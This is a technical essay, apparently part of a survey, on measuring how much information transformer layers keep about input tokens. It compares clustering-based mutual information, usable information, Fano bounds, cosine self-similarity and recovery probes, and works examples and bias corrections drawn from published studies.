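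Suppose a text contains either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability, and layer 1 sets the vector at the second word to zero in both cases. That vector then contains 0 bits about the second word. In layer 2, attention copies the first word's vector to the second position. The vector there now distinguishes "New" from "Los", and therefore "York" from "Angeles", so it contains 1 bit about the second word. The vectors at the two positions together contained this bit in both layers.

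A vector can regain information about its word in two ways. The model may predict the word from the surrounding words, or it may copy the word to other positions in an earlier layer and later copy it back. The test with random replacements favours prediction. If the masked model were copying words back, information about the random tokens should have recovered too, unless the model copies back only words that fit the context.

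I(W; K) can recover from one layer to the next without any information moving between positions, because it need not obey the inequality across layers. The clusters at layer 6 are computed from the layer-6 vectors, not from the layer-5 clusters. If a layer enlarges a small difference between "dog" and "wolf" that was already in the vectors, k-means may separate words it had previously grouped together.

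### The ceiling and the bias

With 1,000 distinct tokens, the mutual information cannot exceed log₂(1000) ≈ 9.97 bits, and it can reach this limit only if all tokens are equally frequent. In ordinary text, some tokens are far more frequent than others. If the nth most frequent token occurs 1/n times as often as the most frequent one, a common approximation, the entropy is about 7.5 bits, and this becomes the upper limit. An estimate of 7 bits would then mean a loss of about 0.5 bits, compared with about 3 bits if all tokens were equally frequent.

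The table also tends to give values that are too high, because chance makes words and clusters look more closely related than they are. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with simulated neurons whose responses have nothing to do with the stimulus, but still appear to carry information about it. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, a study of human choices, uses a standard approximation for the excess. With |W| words, |K| clusters and N occurrences, it is

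Bias ≈ (|W| − 1)(|K| − 1) / (2N ln 2).

For Voita and colleagues' table this gives 999 × 9,999 / (2 × 5,000,000 × 0.693) ≈ 1.44 bits, or a seventh of the ceiling. But the formula assumes that every word could turn up in every cluster. If only R of the word–cluster pairs are possible, the numerator becomes R − |W| − |K| + 1, and the bias can be much smaller:

| Words that could appear in each cluster | Possible pairs | Approximate bias |
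|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.14 bits |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1.44 bits |

The bias is therefore largest in layers that mix words together. Lorenz and colleagues also found in simulations that the bias was greater when the true information was low. Such a bias flattens a curve by raising its low points more than its high ones. Sampling bias is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall and recovery in the masked model, and may even make them look smaller.

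These figures are rough because the formula is only the leading term of an approximation for large samples, and a table with 10 million cells and 5 million occurrences averages half an occurrence per cell. Repeating the estimate on less data is a more direct check. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) describes a correction that recomputes the information from halves and quarters of a data set and extrapolates to an infinite sample. In its simplest form, the correction assumes that halving the data doubles the bias. If all 5 million occurrences give 6.1 bits and the two halves average 6.2, the bias is about 0.1 bits and the corrected estimate is 6.0.

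Their toolbox can also pair the two variables at random, measure the information that remains and subtract it from the estimate. Random pairing is a good test of whether a layer contains any information about the word, but subtracting the result can overcorrect, because random pairing allows every word to appear in every cluster, which may be far from true of the real layer.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) prints the bias formula with a minus sign and then adds the same amount as a correction. Following the printed version would roughly double the bias instead of removing it. The paper's samples are very large relative to its tables, and it mostly reports uncorrected estimates, so the error probably makes little difference to its results.

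To find out how far ahead models plan, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues replace hidden states with codes from a trained neural network, using 64 or 1,024 possible codes. With 64 codes, no estimate can exceed 6 bits, so they compare values only within one experimental set-up. The same caution applies to clustering. Tutek and Šnajder used 1,000 clusters and up to 1 million vectors, so a value in bits from their networks is not comparable with one from Voita and colleagues' transformers.

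### What a falling curve measures

More data would reduce the bias but would not solve a more basic problem. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that many networks give different inputs different vectors at every layer, for almost any choice of weights. If the inputs are discrete, the mutual information between input and layer is then a constant, equal to the entropy of the input.

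Earlier studies had reported that the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden vectors falls during training. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated one of these measurements on a network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, varying the width of the intervals used to group the vectors. With wide intervals, the estimates changed during training. As the intervals became narrower, the estimates approached the entropy of the input, 12 bits. The reported falls therefore came from grouping the vectors into intervals.

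Their argument concerns simple feedforward networks, but Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity proof implies the same conclusion for left-to-right language models. The falling curve that Voita and colleagues found for their left-to-right model therefore cannot show a fall in the true mutual information. The proof does not cover the other two models Voita and colleagues tested.

The curve measures whether different words stay in different clusters. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is 0 for "dog" and 1 for "wolf", and the second is 0 or 10 depending on the context. If all four combinations are equally likely, k-means with two clusters divides the vectors by context, because they differ more in the second coordinate, and I(W; K) is 0. With four clusters, each combination gets its own cluster and I(W; K) is 1 bit. The true mutual information between vector and word is 1 bit in both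 cases.

The example also shows that the estimate depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If the second coordinate were divided by 100, two clusters would be enough to identify the word. A dominant dimension can therefore determine k-means clusters much as it determines cosine similarity. Voita and colleagues describe no standardisation that would prevent this.

Goldfeld and colleagues' solution is to add a small amount of random noise to every neuron. The mutual information then measures how well inputs can be told apart despite the noise, so it can rise and fall. Moderate noise did little harm to a network that classifies handwritten digits, which made 51 errors with a noise level of 0.1 and 50 without noise. But the number of samples needed to estimate the information accurately grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one small network, their theory required 4 billion samples,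 although 4 million were enough in practice. The method is therefore impractical for vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

### Usable information

Another way to get a meaningful quantity is to state who, or what, has to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor receives a vector and assigns a probability to every word. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct word. Let Ent_V(W | H) be the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve, and Ent_V(W) the lowest it can achieve without seeing the vector. The usable information is

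I_V(H → W) = Ent_V(W) − Ent_V(W | H).

With four equally likely words, the average penalty for guessing without the vector is 2 bits. Suppose the best linear classifier assigns probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 to the correct word in four typical occurrences. The penalties are then 0, 1, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1 bit. This is 1 bit less than without the vector, so the layer contains 1 bit of information that linear classifiers can use.

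If the family includes every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If the family is limited, computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain as much information as the decrypted text but are useless to a reader who cannot break the code. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to language models, in which a system that assigned each sentence a unique number would preserve as much mutual information with any linguistic property as BERT does. Usable information can therefore fall and rise between layers even in an injective model.

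To estimate it, one trains a probe on some texts and measures its average penalty on others. A probe that is poorly trained or has seen too little text will usually have a higher penalty than the best member of its family, so the estimate tends to be too low. Estimates from a count table tend to be too high. For simple families, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. Neural estimators of ordinary mutual information do not behave as well. One popular method cannot produce an estimate above the logarithm of its batch size, which is about 10 bits for batches of 1,000.

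As in a recovery test, a dominant dimension need not distort the result. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' objection that usable information depends on scale doesn't apply when the target is a word, since a word has no scale. Their example has a continuous target and a squared-error penalty, so multiplying the target by a can multiply the result by a².

Researchers still have to use judgement in choosing the family, and they should report their choice with every result. This is still an improvement on clustering, which also restricts what counts as information, but in a way that is hard to describe.

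### Turning accuracy into bits

A token identifiability rate counts only whether the top guess is correct, while usable information also depends on how much probability the probe gives the correct word. It is possible to convert one into a bound on the other kind of quantity. Wang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain the word can be when a decoder is right a given share of the time. For a vocabulary of size n and accuracy P, their lower bound on mutual information is

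P log₂(n − 1) − Ent(P),

where Ent(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability P.

For 1,000 words and 90% accuracy, the bound is 8.97 − 0.47 = 8.5 bits. But it assumes that all words are equally frequent. With the more realistic frequencies above, the words have an entropy of only about 7.5 bits, so no vector could contain 8.5 bits about them. Fano's inequality without this assumption gives

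Ent(W) − Ent(P) − (1 − P) log₂(n − 1) ≈ 7.5 − 0.47 − 1.0 ≈ 6.0 bits.

This conversion does not affect Wang and colleagues' ranking of models by recovery, but it does affect their bound in bits, which can be too high to be valid for ordinary text. If the probe's probabilities are available, computing the average penalty directly is simpler.

### What a vector adds to the word

Usable information can also measure what a vector contains beyond the word itself. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a word's layer-0 vector alone and another on this vector joined to the one from a higher layer. Both probes predict some property Y, such as part of speech, and the difference between their penalties is the conditional usable information

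I_V(H → Y | H₀).

The usual method trains a probe on each layer separately and compares the scores. Many words have only one likely part of speech, which the word alone predicts well, so a higher layer is at a disadvantage if it has lost part of the word's identity. A layer that stored the part of speech only when it was unexpected would score badly, even though it would contain exactly the information that context supplies.

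Hewitt and colleagues compared the two methods on ELMo and RoBERTa using linear probes. For part of speech in ELMo, separately trained probes showed a gain over layer 0 of 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the apparent decline was about half as large. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that was absent from layer 0 also persisted into deeper layers, and only the information already available in layer 0 faded. The choice of method did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

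A fall in information about the word can therefore look like a fall in information about grammar. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) builds on the same idea by adding a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict the property. A gain of 0.2 bits would be impressive if context could contribute at most 0.25 bits, but not if it could contribute 2 bits.

### Soft entropy for larger models

Clustering becomes expensive when there are many layers and long vectors. *Learning is Forgetting*, led by Henry Conklin, notes that OLMo2 32B, an open left-to-right model, would require a separate clustering of 5,120-dimensional vectors for each of 64 layers and each of 150 training checkpoints. It instead uses an estimator from Conklin's earlier work, which needs no fitted clusters:

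1. Scale every vector to length 1.
2. Choose 100 random directions once, at the start.
3. For each vector, compute its cosine with every direction, and convert the 100 cosines into shares that add up to 1. The closest directions get most of the total.
4. Average the shares over all vectors at a layer and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for the vectors of each token separately. The estimated mutual information is the overall entropy minus the frequency-weighted average of the token entropies.

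A sharpness setting controls how strongly the shares favour the closest directions. It depends on the number of coordinates in the vector, because cosines between random vectors become smaller in higher dimensions. A direction whose cosine is one standard deviation above average then gets about 20 times the share of an average direction, whatever the model's size.

Suppose there are two directions and two equally frequent words. Every "dog" vector has a share of 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, and every "wolf" vector has the reverse. The average shares are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit, while the shares for each word have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The soft shares therefore lower the estimate to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, even though the vectors identify the word perfectly.

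*Learning is Forgetting* uses 100 directions, which allow at most log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, less than the entropy of the tokens in ordinary text. After dividing by this maximum, the highest estimate of token information in any of its open models was 0.15, or about 1 bit, even though the injectivity proof implies that the vectors determine their tokens completely. The paper therefore presents its estimates as a basis for comparison, not as true values.

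Estimates are also hard to compare because the estimator is sensitive to the same things as cosine similarity. In the earlier example, appending the same large coordinate to every vector raised the average cosine of random pairs from 0 to 0.885. It would also shrink the differences between two vectors' cosines with any random direction to about a third of their former size. Different words would then get more similar shares, and the estimate would fall. The procedure does not subtract the mean. It also ignores vector length, which the paper justifies partly by arguing that length mostly reflects word frequency.

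### Tokens, n-grams and performance

*Learning is Forgetting* applied the estimator to 10,000 text samples at successive stages of OLMo2's training. In the 7B and 32B models, information about the following tokens rose first. At about the point where each model's predictions stopped improving quickly, information about the input began to fall slowly, and it did so for most of the remaining training. The 1B model went through the first phase but did not compress its input in the same way. The 7B model showed the same pattern with 50 directions instead of 100, and with two other collections of text.

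The paper estimates I(C; H | W), the information a vector carries about context beyond the word itself, by comparing groups of vectors for the same token. For two-token sequences, it separates the vectors of "dog" after "hungry" from those of "dog" after "the". It does the same for sequences of three and four tokens. Sequences of up to four tokens accounted for most of the estimated information in OLMo2. The 1B model's vectors carried more information about the token itself and less about its context than those of the larger models.

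The estimates for longer sequences are less certain because many of these sequences occur only once or twice. A single vector's shares are less spread out than the average over many vectors, so rare sequences look more informative than they are. In the paper, estimates for sequences of one to three tokens began to settle by 5,000 samples, but those for four tokens are tentative.

Across 47 open models, average performance on six benchmarks had a correlation of −0.38 with information about the current token, 0.08 with information about the following tokens, and 0.52 with the ratio of the two. Model families differ widely in anisotropy, so some of the −0.38 could reflect the geometry of their vectors instead of the information they retain about words. Anisotropy probably affects the ratio less, because a shared coordinate lowers both estimates.

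All these figures are averages over a model's layers, so a model that retains information about the word in its lower layers and loses it in the upper ones can have the same score as a model that retains half of it in every layer. The OLMo2 results also describe change during training, so they neither confirm nor contradict the curves across layers that Voita and colleagues found. The estimator computes an entropy for each layer before averaging, and publishing those values would allow a direct comparison.

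Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) report results by layer for Llama 3.2-1B in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They compress each vector into a string of zeros and ones and estimate the entropy of these strings. The entropy was higher in deeper layers, where it also took more preceding text to level off. But the entropy of the vectors combines information about the word and its context, so it can rise with depth even while information about the word falls.

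## What one measure does and does not imply about another

A word's vectors in different contexts can have low cosine similarity and still identify the word every time, or be nearly identical and leave the word in doubt. A single-layer model, simple enough to work out by hand, shows when one measure is a guide to another.

### An offset, a word part and a context part

Suppose that a layer gives word w in context c the vector

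h = m·o + a·u(w) + b·v(c).

The vector o is the same for every token, u(w) depends only on the word, and v(c) depends only on the context. These vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and no two occurrences have the same context. The numbers m, a and b are the sizes of the shared offset, the word part and the context part.

The squared length of every h is then m² + a² + b². Two occurrences of the same word have the offset and the word part in common, so their dot product is m² + a². Occurrences of different words have only the offset in common, which gives m². Dividing by the squared length gives

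Self-similarity = (m² + a²) / (m² + a² + b²),

Baseline = m² / (m² + a² + b²).

The adjusted score is the difference between them, a² / (m² + a² + b²). Normalised self-similarity is a² / (a² + b²), because m cancels.

A linear map can recover the word by taking the dot product of h with each word's direction. The dot product equals a for the correct word and 0 for every other word. If a is not 0, the map always identifies the word, and the vector contains all Ent(W) bits of information about it, however large m and b are.

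| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes m, a, b | 0, 1, 3 | 10, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 1 |
| Self-similarity | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Adjusted self-similarity | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Normalised self-similarity | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Words a linear map recovers | All | All | Chance level |
| I(W; H) | Ent(W) | Ent(W) | 0 |

Layers B and C have the same raw self-similarity, although every word can be identified from its vectors in B and none can in C. The adjusted score is ten times as high in A as in B, although neither layer has lost any information. In layer B, the word part accounts for half of each vector's squared distance from the offset, but the offset is so large that this half adds only 0.01 to the cosine.

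A normalised score above 0, if larger than sampling error, implies that the vectors carry some information about the word, because different words then have different average directions. A score of 0 does not rule out such information. Suppose "dog" has the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often, and "wolf" has (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each word's vectors average to zero and every score is 0, but a lookup table identifies the word every time. A linear classifier would get at most three of the four vectors right.

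The right angles in the model are an idealisation, because a space with 768 coordinates has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and real text has far more words and contexts than that. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value. In layer A, the context part would then shift each word's score by about 3 × 0.036 = 0.11, far less than the correct word's lead of 1. With b = 10, the typical shift would be 0.36, and the largest of 1,000 such shifts would often exceed 1, so this map would start to make mistakes. Self-similarity would already be down to about 0.01.

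### Words with nearly the same vector

The reverse case arises when different words have similar word parts. Suppose "is" has the vectors (20, 0), (20, 1), …, (20, 9) in ten equally likely contexts, and "was" has (20, 1), (20, 2), …, (20, 10) in the same contexts. Each word has a self-similarity of about 0.98, but the average cosine between an "is" and a "was" is also about 0.98. Only (20, 0) and (20, 10) identify the word, and they make up a tenth of all occurrences. If the two words are equally common, the best decoder is right 55% of the time, and the vector contains 0.1 of a possible 1 bit of information about the word.

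Comparing "is" directly with "was" would reveal the problem, but a baseline of random words would not, because random pairs seldom contain two words this similar.

Voita and colleagues plotted occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" using t-SNE, a method that draws vectors on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. The four words became mixed in the layers of the translation model and the left-to-right model, but separated in the masked model. The plot illustrates the confusion but not the high cosines, because it does not give the words' self-similarity.

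Words whose vectors are close together can still be easy to recover. In the example, anyone who knows the context can always tell "is" from "was", because their second coordinates differ by 1. SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs a text token by token, can use the context in this way because it has already recovered the preceding tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers every token if the error in each observed vector is less than half the smallest distance between the candidates' vectors. A decoder given only the vector must also handle variation due to context, which may be much larger than that distance.

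### From a recovery rate to bits

A high recovery rate does guarantee a large amount of information, provided that the decoder sees only the vector. The guarantee comes from Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain in two steps. Someone who has the decoder's guess first asks whether it is right. If the error rate is e, the answer is worth Ent(e) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability e. If the guess is wrong, n − 1 words remain, which leave at most log₂(n − 1) bits of uncertainty. So

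Ent(W | guess) ≤ Ent(e) + e log₂(n − 1).

The decoder computes its guess from H alone, so by the data-processing inequality the guess cannot contain more information about W than H does. The same limit therefore applies to Ent(W | H).

For 1,000 equally likely words and an error rate of 7%, the two terms are 0.37 and 0.70 bits, so the vector must retain at least 9.97 − 1.06 ≈ 8.9 bits of information about the word. A simpler version of the inequality, which sets the first term to a full bit, gives a lower bound of only 8.3 bits.

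A low recovery rate is compatible with either low or high mutual information. With an error rate of 93%, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 0.33 bits, but the true amount could be as high as 9.97. Because the inequality gives only lower bounds, a model with a higher bound need not retain more information. Wang and colleagues' recovery tests therefore do not establish their conclusion that masked models such as RoBERTa retain more mutual information than left-to-right models. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the left-to-right models should have lost essentially no information. The tests do support the narrower conclusion that a linear decoder can extract more information from the masked models.

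Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for tests that accept a near miss, such as "was" for "is". If the 1,000 words form groups of four and any word from the right group counts as correct, an error rate of 7% guarantees about 7.0 bits instead of 8.9. The difference is close to the 2 bits of uncertainty within a group of four.

Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer, which is also an error rate of 7%. This does not guarantee 8.9 bits of mutual information, because their lookup considered only the tokens of one text. Suppose a layer sorts 1,000 equally likely words into 100 groups of ten and keeps only the group. If no text contains two words from the same group, a lookup within the text is always right, but a search of the whole vocabulary is right only 10% of the time. The vector contains 6.6 bits about the word.

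Scarlett and Cevher's conditional version of Fano's inequality applies when the decoder has extra knowledge, and it counts only the candidates consistent with that knowledge. With 58 equally likely candidates and an error rate of 7%, it guarantees at least 5.1 of the 5.9 bits needed to identify the token. These bits only help to pick a token from a known list.

### Changes that leave a measure the same

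Layers A and B differ in self-similarity but not in recovery because the measures respond to different changes in the vectors.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Rotating all vectors, or multiplying them all by the same positive number |
| Cosine similarity after subtracting the mean | The same changes, and adding one vector to all the others |
| Best linear probe with a constant term | Any invertible linear map, and adding one vector to all the others |
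| True mutual information | Any invertible map |

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that rotations preserve dot products and distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) adds that uniform rescaling preserves angles. Adding the same offset to every embedding does change the cosine, as layer B illustrates. Subtracting the mean makes a similarity measure insensitive to such an offset, according to *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023).

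Applying an invertible linear map to the vectors does not change what a linear probe can recover. If a matrix G recovers the word from h, and an invertible matrix M turns h into Mh, then GM⁻¹ recovers the word from Mh just as well. But such a map can give layer A almost any self-similarity. Dividing the components along the context directions by 3 raises it from 0.10 to 0.50, and dividing them by 30 raises it to 0.99.

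This holds only for the best possible probe. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so a probe whose training is stopped early depends on the scale of the vectors. Brunner and colleagues stopped training early, so their recovery rates may depend somewhat on scale.

Unrestricted probes also need enough data. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish layers with at least as many coordinates as there are examples, if the vectors are linearly independent. Similarly, a linear map can fit any labels on 768 linearly independent BERT vectors, so its accuracy on the training texts doesn't show what the vectors encode.

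Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore the scale of different directions. Those in favour argue that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, so the network's output need not change. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale carries information, because image networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components. The evidence for scale is weaker in language models. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions dominating cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had hardly any effect on the models' predictions.

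Mutual information is invariant to even more transformations than a linear probe is, because no invertible map F changes it. By the data-processing inequality, F(H) cannot contain more information about W than H does, and since F⁻¹ turns F(H) back into H, it cannot contain less. *Estimating Mutual Information* proves the same result for smooth invertible maps by showing that the map changes the joint and marginal densities by factors that cancel. *Beyond Normal* (2023) extends it to all continuous maps that send different inputs to different outputs.

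Because of this invariance, high mutual information does not imply that any practical probe will succeed. Goldfeld and colleagues observe that a network without noise can store information in arbitrarily fine variations of its vectors. A difference of a billionth counts as much toward true mutual information as a difference of 10.

### Clustering brings the geometry back

Estimates based on clusters or intervals lack this invariance. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of 20 studies, explains that shrinking all the vectors has the same effect as widening the intervals, which tends to lower the estimate.

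The k-means method has no fixed interval width, so uniform rescaling does not affect it, but stretching or shrinking only some directions does. If layer A has ten words and ten contexts, and each word appears once in each context, then changing the context moves a vector by a squared distance of 2b² = 18, while changing the word moves it by only 2a² = 2. With ten clusters, the best k-means solution therefore gives each context its own cluster, and I(W; K) is 0.

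Shrinking the context directions to a tenth of their size changes the squared distances to 0.18 and 2. K-means then gives each word its own cluster, and I(W; K) rises to log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits. Both before and after the shrinking, the true mutual information is 3.32 bits and a linear probe recovers every word.

In this example, the estimate depends on the size of a relative to b. The same relative size determines normalised self-similarity, which rises from 0.10 to 0.92 when the context directions shrink. So if a clustering estimate and a cosine measure both fall from one layer to the next, the second result does not independently confirm the first.

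Adding noise to the vectors, as Goldfeld and colleagues do, also removes the invariance, because the same noise hides more differences when the vectors are smaller. Geiger compares the standard deviation of the noise to the width of an interval.

Carrara and Ernst (2019), in *On the Estimation of Mutual Information*, argue that a good estimator should be robust to changes that leave true mutual information the same. To test this on a language model, one could multiply a layer's vectors by a random invertible matrix and repeat the estimate. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, they partly reflect the geometry of the vectors.

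### Information about the word and about the context

A clustering estimate is still useful as a description of what the clusters separate, and it becomes more useful alongside a second number from the same table of counts. Word and context together determine the vector, and the vector determines its cluster K. As Geiger notes for networks without noise, the information that K contains about the whole input is then simply the entropy of K. It splits in the same way as the information in H:

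Ent(K) = I(W; K) + I(C; K | W).

The first part is about the word and the second is about the context. The second part equals Ent(K | W), the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once the word is known, so it can be computed without describing the contexts.

In the earlier table of "dog" and "wolf", the three clusters contain 40%, 20% and 40% of the occurrences, so Ent(K) is 1.52 bits. Of this, 0.80 bits are information about the word. The other 0.72 bits are information about the context, because each word has 80% of its occurrences in one cluster and 20% in another.

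The same split for the ten words and ten contexts gives:

| Clusters and size of the context part | Ent(K) | About the word | About the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clusters, b = 3 | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| 10 clusters, b = 0.3 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 100 clusters, either size | 6.64 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

With only ten clusters, a cluster label can carry at most 3.32 bits, which information about the word and its context must share. If I(W; K) falls from one layer to the next while Ent(K) stays the same, this may only mean that the differences between contexts have grown relative to those between words. With 100 clusters, the label has enough capacity for information about both word and context.

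Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that, without clustering, both parts of the split are at their maximum in every layer of a left-to-right model, so the split cannot show how the layers differ.

Recovery tests measure how much of an embedding's information about the word a given decoder can use. Self-similarity is more closely related to the information about context, because it falls as the embeddings of a word's occurrences spread out, and Ent(K | W) measures that spread in bits. A fall in self-similarity is therefore not, by itself, evidence that information about the word has been lost.

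The part about the context can also be large when a layer has gained nothing useful. If Voita and colleagues' 10,000 clusters were all the same size, Ent(K) would be 13.3 bits. Their tokens have an entropy of about 7.5 bits, so at least 5.8 bits would count as information about context in every layer. At layer 0, all of those bits would be about the token's position.

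## What the measures say about each layer

The table compares published results for masked, left-to-right and translation models. The cosine columns come from Ethayarajh and from Timkey and van Schijndel, and the last column comes from Voita and colleagues. The recovery rate for BERT comes from Brunner and colleagues, and the recovery results for left-to-right models come from Rizwan and colleagues. A dash marks a measurement that none of these studies made.

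| Model type | Raw cosine between a word's occurrences | Corrected cosine | Recovery of the input token | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | BERT, last layer: above 0.37, the average for random words | Baseline subtracted: falls with depth. Five coordinates removed: high in every layer | BERT: declines slowly, to 93% in the last layer | Six-layer model: falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
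| Left-to-right | GPT-2, last layer: about 0.89, the same as for random words | Baseline subtracted: falls to about 0. Five coordinates removed: high in every layer | Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3: lowest near the middle, then a partial recovery and a second fall | Six-layer model: falls steadily |
| Translation | — | — | — | Six-layer model: falls, but less sharply |

The cosine results for GPT-2 contradict one another most sharply, although they come from the same vectors. The analyses differ only in how they treat shared and dominant directions.

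Because the baseline also sets the maximum adjusted score, a baseline that differs between layers can change how the score varies across them. Timkey and van Schijndel's baselines for BERT give a maximum that falls from 0.85 at layer 1 to 0.49 at layer 11, then rises to 0.63 at layer 12. If differences between words made up half of the directional variance at every layer, the adjusted score would still fall from 0.42 to 0.25 and then rise to 0.32.

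In GPT-2, the maximum rises from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.54 at layer 8, then falls to 0.12 at layer 12. The baseline therefore cannot explain a decline over the first eight layers, but it could explain much of the decline over the last four. These figures apply only roughly to Ethayarajh's curves, because the two studies used different texts.

The last two columns also differ for left-to-right models. Voita and colleagues' estimate falls at every layer, while Rizwan and colleagues' linear maps do worst near the middle and improve after it. Rizwan and colleagues tested much deeper models, and Voita and colleagues' six-layer network may be too shallow to show the same pattern. The methods also differ, because clustering follows the directions of greatest variation and a linear map need not. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that neither curve shows the true mutual information.

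### The top layers of masked models

Ethayarajh describes BERT's upper layers as more context-specific than its lower ones. Brunner and colleagues recover 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer. Voita and colleagues conclude that the top layers of a masked model recreate the token's identity. Zhao and colleagues summarise all three papers as observing that higher layers are more contextualised than lower ones. That summary is fair for left-to-right models, but it leaves out Voita and colleagues' finding about the masked model.

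A word can have low cosine similarity across contexts and still be easy to recover, because a linear map can ignore the directions in which context varies. It is less clear whether information about the word rises or falls near the top layers, since tokens become slightly harder to recover with depth in BERT, but the estimated information rises in Voita and colleagues' model.

Part of the difference could come from the models. BERT-base has twice as many layers as Voita and colleagues' masked model, and it learned to predict whether one sentence follows another. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared the layers of ELMo, BERT, XLNet and two generations of GPT, and found that lower layers were more alike across models than higher ones. Results about one model's higher layers are therefore less likely to apply to another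 model than results about its lower layers.

Voita and colleagues compared layers using canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of coordinates in one set of vectors that correlate with combinations in another. They found that models with different training objectives differed far more than models that shared an objective but started from different random values. Wu and colleagues found that a transformer trained with ELMo's objective resembled GPT more than it resembled BERT or XLNet. So the six-layer masked model is a better guide to BERT than a left-to-right model would be, but it doesn't replace measuring BERT itself.

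Voita and colleagues estimate information about the word type, while Brunner and colleagues try to identify the input vector at one position. Under the second measure, a decoder that confuses two copies of the same word may count as wrong.

This could matter in practice because masked models lose positional information. For each occurrence of a word, Voita and colleagues found the five nearest vectors and measured how far apart their positions in the sentence were. These distances grew with depth, and grew more in the masked and left-to-right models than in the translation model. A masked model can therefore lose information about a token's position while regaining information about its word. If Brunner and colleagues counted copies as errors, as their definition implies, the slow decline in their recovery rate could reflect a loss of positional information alone.

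The methods could produce different curves across layers even for the same model and target. If differences between contexts grow in the middle layers and shrink near the top, clustering will mix different words in the middle layers and separate them near the top, while a linear map can identify the words throughout. The top layers would then make the word easier to find by distance without restoring any lost information.

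If BERT also reconstructed token identity near the top, occurrences of a word should become more similar there once the dominant coordinate is removed. But Luo and colleagues removed that coordinate and still found that self-similarity decreased with depth. Li and Subramani's linear probes for a word's dictionary form also became less accurate with depth, especially in masked models. These broad trends could hide a small recovery in the last layer or two, but so far the evidence for reconstruction comes from the six-layer models, not BERT.

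Voita and colleagues' plot of "is", "are", "was" and "were" also supports their view that the top layers predict a word instead of retrieving it. Some of the plotted occurrences are masked, as in training. These form their own cluster in the first layer, then separate through the higher layers. The model had no input word to preserve at these positions, so it must have worked out the word from its surroundings.

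At a masked position, all the information the vector carries about the word comes from context. This weakens the assumption that a vector cannot both depend on context and identify its word.

Wu and colleagues also connect their results to Ethayarajh's through a localisation score, which is high when individual coordinates in different layers behave alike relative to the layers as a whole. The score mostly increases with depth, and they see a correspondence with context-specificity. But any two quantities that change steadily with depth will appear to correspond, and the localisation score does not compare occurrences of the same word. It is therefore weak support for the claim that upper layers depend more on context.

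### Do the upper layers interpret words better?

A word's vectors can vary a lot between sentences without reflecting what the word means in each one. Zhao and colleagues' semantic classes can be used to check whether they do, because a classifier can identify the right class only if the vector contains the relevant meaning.

"Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing" used Wiki-PSE, a collection of Wikipedia text in which more than 17 million words are labelled with a semantic class. "Airheads", for example, is labelled "food" where it refers to a candy and "art" where it refers to a film. The study sampled up to 100 contexts for each combination of word and class. For each layer of BERT, it trained 34 small neural networks, one per class, to decide whether an occurrence of a word belonged to that class.

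The test set contained 44,250 words in 2.7 million contexts. Zhao and colleagues scored each combination of word and class once, so that frequent words would not dominate the result. They counted a combination as correct if the network classified at least half of its contexts correctly.

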